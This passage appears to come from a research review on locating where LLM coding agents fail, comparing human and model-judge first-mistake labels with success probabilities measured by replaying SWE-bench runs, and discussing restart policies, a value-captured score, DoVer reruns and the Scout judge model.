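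Findings about perceived momentum are harder to apply to agents, because an agent's streaks can be real. The ten players could not influence one another, whereas a single model may take every step of a run, with its earlier mistakes still in the text it reads. Twenty sound steps are some evidence that the agent can do the task, so a viewer may be right to grow more confident as she reads them. If she then marks the first error after the streak, she could be responding to a real drop in the chance of success. To separate this from a mistaken belief in momentum, researchers would have to place the same error after different sequences of steps and match the agent's actual chances of success before and after the error across those sequences.

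It is also unclear whether annotators would excuse an agent as participants excused the athletes. Participants blamed the last athlete less only if she knew that the team was out. A language-model agent may write that the task now looks impossible and then carry on carelessly. Some annotators may take that statement as a sign that the agent knew and overlook its later mistakes, while others may treat it as just more text in the log and mark them.

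## Testing labelled steps against measured changes in the chance of success

Anyone can calculate the team's chance of winning after each guess in the guessing game, but researchers can't calculate an agent's chance of success from its log. They have to measure it by replay, restarting the agent partway through its own run. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for 107 failed runs of two coding agents. They then checked whether the agent's chance of success fell at the steps that a person and several language models had marked as the first mistake.

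### From a failed run to a curve

The main agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight language model, and had at most 100 steps to fix a reported bug in a real software project. Its tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that checks each fix by running the project's tests. The agent tried 150 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 68% of its runs. Shen and colleagues took failed runs only from the 21 tasks it solved two to six times. If an agent never solves a task, its chance of success is zero from the start, so no step can lower it.

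Restarting a run from step 20 requires restoring the files to their exact state at that step. The researchers re-executed the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and compared each output and the list of changed files with the record. They dropped any run that differed beyond details such as timestamps. This removed about a quarter of runs, mostly because a command had printed something random, and left 47 failed runs of the main agent.

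From a restored point, the agent receives its history up to that step and continues with new random choices for the steps it has left. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the value at that point. Monte Carlo labels in mathematics are estimated in the same way, but they are used as training data, while these estimates are used to test the labelled steps.

The researchers concentrated their sampling where the chance of success seemed to change. They began with eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50 and every tenth step after that. Where neighbouring estimates differed by at least 0.25, they sampled steps in between to locate the drop more precisely, then brought the total to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. They ran more to find where the chance of success had disappeared, and at least 16 on each side of the steps that the main model judges had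 marked. The 47 curves took 15,576 continuations, an average of 331 each.

With $V_t$ for the value after step $t$, the responsibility share of a step in a failed run is its value drop divided by the value at the start:

$$\rho_t = \frac{V_{t-1} - V_t}{V_0}.$$

The shares add up to 1 because the individual drops add up to the total drop. In the key-and-bridge world, when an agent leaves the key behind, its chance of success falls from 0.4 to 0, so that step has a share of 1. When an agent takes the key and then falls, its chance rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and then drops to 0. Taking the key has a share of −1 because it helped, and the fall has a share of 2.

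The decisive step is the one with the largest drop in the chance of success. In 13 of the 47 runs, the measurements could not narrow the drop to a single step, so the decisive interval spans several steps. The point of no return is the earliest step from which the chance of success stays at or below 0.15, with 95% confidence. At a point with 24 continuations, all 24 have to fail, because a single success would raise the upper confidence limit from 0.10 to 0.19.

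A failure is a cliff if the largest drop makes up at least half of the total size of all the drops, and erosion if it does not. Shen and colleagues apply this test to a smoothed curve that never rises. Without smoothing, every random dip would count as a drop and almost every failure would look like erosion. The smoothing also hid what seem to be real recoveries in two of the 47 runs.

### Cliffs and erosion

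Only 17 of the 47 failures were cliffs, in which a single step accounted for most of the lost chance of success. In the other 30, the agent lost its chances over many steps. The decisive step usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. Reads, in which the agent only looked at something, made up 81% of decisive steps, but they also made up 75% of all steps.

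The step that causes a cliff can look unremarkable. In one run, the agent had to fix a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. After step 5, when it had read the relevant code, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6 it decided that the fault must be in a different class and searched for that class instead, and after this none of 32 succeeded. The search itself did no harm, but the agent had committed to a wrong diagnosis. The human annotator marked step 20, three of the four main model judges marked step 17, and the fourth marked step 49, where the agent ran a test that passed.

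In one erosion-type failure, from the algebra library SymPy, 6 of 8 continuations succeeded after step 5. The agent then pursued a mistaken idea about which function was at fault, and its chance of success fell gradually until the point of no return at step 28. Two judges marked step 7, where the idea first appeared, and the other two marked step 34, where the agent applied its fix. The human marked step 30. Any single step an annotator chooses for this run will leave out most of the loss.

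Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similarly large differences between steps in question-answering tasks in their paper on *CARL*, a training method for search agents. They took 294 states from 70 tasks, resampled the agent's action in each state, and let the agent continue with its most probable choices from there. They measured a state's criticality by the standard deviation of the resulting rewards, a form of state importance weighted by the agent's own policy. In over half of the states, resampling left the outcome almost unchanged. In about 10%, the standard deviation exceeded 0.4, which for a reward of 0 or 1 means that between 20% and 80% of the resampled actions led to success.

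CARL avoids most of the computation this measurement requires by using the entropy of the agent's actions as a rough substitute. High-criticality states tended to have higher entropy, but the reported effect size implies that a randomly chosen high-criticality state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen low-criticality one only about 71% of the time. The search tasks also had only about four states each, so they can't show whether the chance of success falls gradually over long runs, as it did in most of the coding runs.

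### Where the human's labels fell

One person with a background in software engineering labelled 30 of the 47 failed runs, mixed with ten successful ones. The annotator followed Traverse's rule of marking the earliest mistake and did not know which runs had failed, what the curves looked like or what the models had answered. The annotator labelled seven of the failed runs "no mistake". The table compares the labels for the other 23 failed runs with the decisive interval and the point of no return, and gives the model judges' labels in separate rows.

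| Labels | Before the interval | Inside it | After it, up to the point of no return | After the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 30 runs | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Four model judges, 47 runs | 67 | 7 | 45 | 43 |
| Four model judges, second agent, 60 runs | 88 | 14 | 72 | 43 |

The human's labels were mostly late. The median label came six steps after the decisive step. Only one of the 23 matched it exactly, and the only other label inside an interval fell in one that was ten steps wide. Hindsight is a less likely explanation here than in studies where annotators know that every run failed, because this annotator did not know the outcomes, although the end of a log can reveal the result. Shen and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, that a wrong decision usually becomes visible only when the agent acts on it.

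The ten late labels are not as bad as they sound, because in three of those runs the agent's estimated chance of success was already 15% or less at the start. One of those three runs had its point of no return at step 0, so any label would have counted as too late.

A more direct check is whether the value fell at the labelled step itself. The researchers had enough continuations to measure this for only ten of the 23 labels. They found no drop at five of the ten, and a drop of at least 0.2 at two. These ten are not a random sample, because the researchers concentrated their sampling on steps that a model judge had marked and on steps where the value had already seemed to fall. The other 13 labels could well coincide with drops less often.

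However, the labels were far from random. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model that read the same pages under the same instructions, chose the same step as the human in nine runs. Only one of those nine steps lay inside the decisive interval. Two readers can therefore agree on a mistake they see in the log and both be wrong about where the agent's chances fell, so high agreement between annotators is weak evidence that their labels measure changes in the chance of success.

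### Where the model judges' labels fell

The four main judges, all OpenAI models, placed 41% of their labels before the decisive interval and 54% after it. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra tended to mark early steps that looked wrong but had not yet lowered the chance of success, while GPT-5.5 and o3 tended to mark late steps. Those 162 labels contain fewer than four independent opinions per run, because GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer on 44 of the 47 failed runs.

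At 66% of the judges' labels, the measured value did not fall. Shen and colleagues combine these labels with those that came after the decisive drop and report that 81% are symptoms, meaning places where the failure shows instead of where it began. That category is too broad because it includes labels on harmless early steps, before anything has gone wrong.

The second agent ran on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B and solved 34% of its runs. On 60 of its failures, the measured value did not fall at 63% of the judges' labels, and 14 of 217 labels lay inside the decisive interval. The mix of shapes was also similar, with 40 cases of erosion and 20 cliffs. These results support the finding about model judges, but no person labelled these runs, so the human result still depends on one annotator and one agent.

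Running out of steps was also a bigger problem for this agent. It happened in 58% of its continuations, well above the researchers' own limit of 35%. When the researchers repeated the first round of sampling on ten runs and gave every continuation the full 100 steps, the decisive step moved later in all ten. Some of the measured losses therefore came from the agent having too few steps left, which an annotator looking for wrong decisions would have no reason to mark.

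### How exact the measurement is

The measured decisive step is uncertain, which limits how often even a perfect label could match it. Shen and colleagues treated each fitted curve as the truth, simulated the whole sampling schedule 20 times, and checked how often the simulated measurements recovered the curve's largest drop. They recovered the exact step in 28% of repetitions (39% on cliffs and 22% on erosion) and came within three steps in 47%.

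An annotator who always knew the true step would therefore match the measured one only about 28% of the time. The human matched it exactly in 1 of 23 cases (4%). Allowing three steps either way, the human matched 5 of 23 (22%), compared with a ceiling of about 47%. The labels fall short of both ceilings, but by much less than they fall short of 100%.

Measuring the drop at the label avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on finding the decisive step. However, 16 continuations on each side of the label can easily miss a small drop. If the true chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.4, samples of that size will show no fall about a third of the time. Finding no drop at one label is therefore weak evidence, and the pattern across many labels is more convincing.

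Shen and colleagues consider the point of no return more robust than the decisive step. In one run, however, they certified it at step 76, and all eight continuations from step 96 succeeded. By their definition, the chance of success should have stayed near zero from step 76 onwards. The certificate may be sound in most runs, but a labelled step that comes after it may still affect the outcome.

The values also depend on the step budget, even for the main agent. When the first round of sampling was repeated with the full 100 steps, the decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six of ten runs and moved later in the other four, including from step 6 to step 41 in the Matplotlib run. With only eight continuations per point, this could be luck, but it makes the sharp drop in that run look less certain than it did from the count of 9 successes against none.

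### Restarting the agent

If a label identifies where a run was lost, a controller should be able to use it to decide when to give up and start again. Shen and colleagues tested this by calculating the agent's chance of success if it discarded its work at a given step and restarted the task with its remaining steps. Their restart point is the earliest step at which restarting gives a chance of success at least 0.1 higher than continuing. The table gives the calculated success on the 47 failed runs and on a random run of the same tasks.

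| When the agent restarts | Failed runs | Random run |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.44 |
| Measured restart point | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Measured decisive step | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Measured point of no return | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| OpenAI o3's label | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Always at step 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Restarting at the step a judge labelled lowered the chance of success on a random run by 0.03 to 0.08 across the four main judges, while using the measured restart point raised it by 0.13. But on the failed runs alone, GPT-6.1 Sol's labels did slightly better than the measured restart point. They did worse overall because GPT-6.1 Sol also marked a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs, and the calculation includes the loss from restarting those. It includes no such loss for the policies based on measured values, because the researchers had curves only for failed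 runs and assumed that these policies would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed.

That assumption accounts for much of the difference. With the same protection, GPT-6.1 Sol's labels would probably have gained about as much as the restart point, which took hundreds of extra runs to calculate. The experiment does show that these judges are bad at telling a failing run from a successful one. The human marked only one of the ten successful runs, so restarts at the human's labels might have done better, but Shen and colleagues don't report that test.

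They checked the value of restarting with real runs. Thirty of the 47 failures had a restart point, and eight fresh attempts from each succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing. In 13 of these cases the restart point was step 0, where continuing and starting afresh are the same, so any difference is noise. Fresh attempts there succeeded 26% of the time, against an estimated 27% for continuing. In the other 17 cases they succeeded 49% of the time, against an estimated 25%. So restarting at a later measured point did help, by more than the overall average indicates.

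For the second agent, the calculated gain at the restart point was only 0.05, and restarting at any of the four judges' labels again lowered success. Restarting helps an agent less when it usually fails and rarely finishes quickly.

A developer could also rewind the run to just before the marked step and keep the earlier work. An inexact label is good enough for this if it comes before the run loses much of its chance of success. Eighteen of the human's 23 labels came after the decisive interval, so rewinding to them would usually restore a run that had already lost much of that chance. Many of the model judges' early labels would work better here, even though they look like errors when scored against the decisive step.

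### Scoring by value captured

Exact matching makes little sense when the loss is spread out. Shen and colleagues propose scoring a label by the share of the run's total loss that lies close to it. For a label at step $m$ and a margin of $k$ steps, the value captured is

$$\mathrm{VC}_k(m) = \frac{\max\big(0,\; V_{m-1-k} - V_{m+k}\big)}{V_0 - V_T},$$

where $V_T$ is the value at the end of the run. With $k = 1$ the window covers three steps. A random choice captures 0.04 on average, about what three steps out of a typical 75 should contain. An answer of "no mistake" scores zero.

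The researchers compared this score with a second one, which measures how well labels agree, to within one step, with those of other model judges. The second score leaves out closely related models.

| Source of the label | Value captured | Agreement with other judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model | 0.07 | 0.30 |
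| The agent's first edit | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Human, 30 runs only | 0.14 | 0.23 |

GPT-6 Luna ranks first by agreement with other judges' labels but only fourth by value captured. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol capture the most value but rank below both Luna and GPT-5.5 on agreement. A benchmark that used other judges' labels as its answer key would therefore have ranked the wrong judge first for finding where the agent lost its chances of success. The two rankings were still moderately correlated (Kendall's tau of 0.56) across nine sources, which included some simple rules, such as always choosing step 1. Because the reference labels came from models, this result doesn't show that a benchmark built on careful human labels would be equally misleading.

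The human's score of 0.14 counts seven "no mistake" answers as zeros. Averaged over the 23 labels given, the score is about 0.18, slightly above the best judges. That difference means little because the human labelled a smaller set of runs, but the score is more than four times what a randomly chosen step would get. Human first-mistake labels therefore carry information about where an agent's chances of success fell, although they rarely identify the exact step.

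Value captured also has a weakness because labels near a drop score well whether or not the annotator understood the drop. An annotator who marks a harmless typing error next to the wrong diagnosis gets the full score. Written reasons for each label, like those MP-Bench collects, would help distinguish annotators who understood the drop from those who only marked a step near it.

### Changing the step instead of repeating it

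Restarting an agent without changing anything shows whether its chances fell at a step, but not whether correcting the step would have saved the run. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests the correction directly. Its system splits the log of a failed run into attempts, one for each new plan the agents made. In each attempt, a language model identifies a step that may be faulty and rewrites the plan or instruction there, and the agents continue from that point. If the run then succeeds, this supports the model's diagnosis, and if it fails even though the agents carried out the change faithfully, this counts against it.

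In the rerun, 18% of failed attempts succeeded on one set of web tasks, 28% on a set of general-assistant questions, and 49% on mathematics problems with a different agent system. On the first two sets, the rerun confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the proposed explanations and left the rest unresolved.

A successful rerun does not prove that the marked step caused the failure. Language-model agents vary between attempts, so some failed runs would succeed on a second try with no change. The rewritten instruction may also contain help that the original agent never had. Repeating each rerun without the edit would give the right baseline, and comparing the two success rates would combine DoVer's approach with that of Shen and colleagues.

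Ma and colleagues also found that any of several changes could rescue the same run, which supports the argument behind MP-Bench that a failure can have several valid explanations. When they re-examined 29 runs from Who&When, they judged the human label uncertain in 14, often because the agents had tried several strategies and each had failed differently. In seven of those 14, they found no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 matched the human label in 53% of the other 15 runs but only 7% of the uncertain ones, so low scores on Who&When partly reflect doubtful labels.

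### The case for first-mistake labels

Traverse defines a mistake as a decision that was wrong on the evidence the agent had. Its labels were never meant to measure the chance of success, and Rahman and colleagues found 343 runs that contained a mistake and still solved the task. The rule also excludes steps in which the agent only reads something, and 81% of the main agent's decisive steps were reads. An annotator could still mark the thought behind a read, such as the wrong diagnosis in the Matplotlib run, but only if it was already unreasonable at that point. The annotator was right to pass over a sensible guess that turned out badly, however much it lowered the agent's chances.

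Mistakes in coding also often do little damage. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, coding agents still solved the task roughly three times in four after a first mistake, because failing tests and error messages helped them correct it. Agents working in a terminal recovered less than one time in five. First mistakes may therefore match drops in the chance of success much better in terminal tasks. The results of Shen and colleagues come from a single coding benchmark, so they can't rule this out.

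Labels can also identify mistakes in tasks where the success curve shows no change. The main agent failed all eight attempts at 28 of the 150 tasks, so a curve for one of those failures would be flat at zero. A reader could still point to a misread file or a false assumption that the developers ought to fix. The curves also describe only this agent, and a more capable agent's chance of success might not have fallen at the same step.

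The best practical support for the labels comes from Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model that Rahman and colleagues trained to judge every step of a run. They trained it first on written analyses that agreed with the human-verified step labels, then with rewards for matching those labels. For failed runs, most of the reward is the share of correct steps it recognises multiplied by the share of wrong steps it catches. Multiplying the shares means that Scout earns none of this part of the reward if it calls every step correct, whereas averaging them would give it half.

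Rahman and colleagues then used Scout to choose among several finished runs of the same task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 terminal tasks, success rose from 81.8% for a single run to 90.2% for the run Scout chose. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, reached 84.3% when choosing from the same runs. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout raised success from 75.6% to 78.0%, though Gemini 3.0 Flash came close with 77.4%. On BixBench, a set of biological data-analysis tasks not used in Scout's training, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

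These gains show that training on first-mistake and step labels can produce a useful judge, which is evidence against the labels being mostly noise. The gains don't show that the labels mark the right steps, because Scout chose runs by its estimated probability that the whole run was correct and never used the step it would have marked. A model trained only on whether each run passed might have done as well, but the main comparisons are with general-purpose models. To test whether the marked steps are the right ones, researchers could rewind failed runs to just before the step Scout marks and compare the success rate with that of rewinding the same distance without Scout's help.
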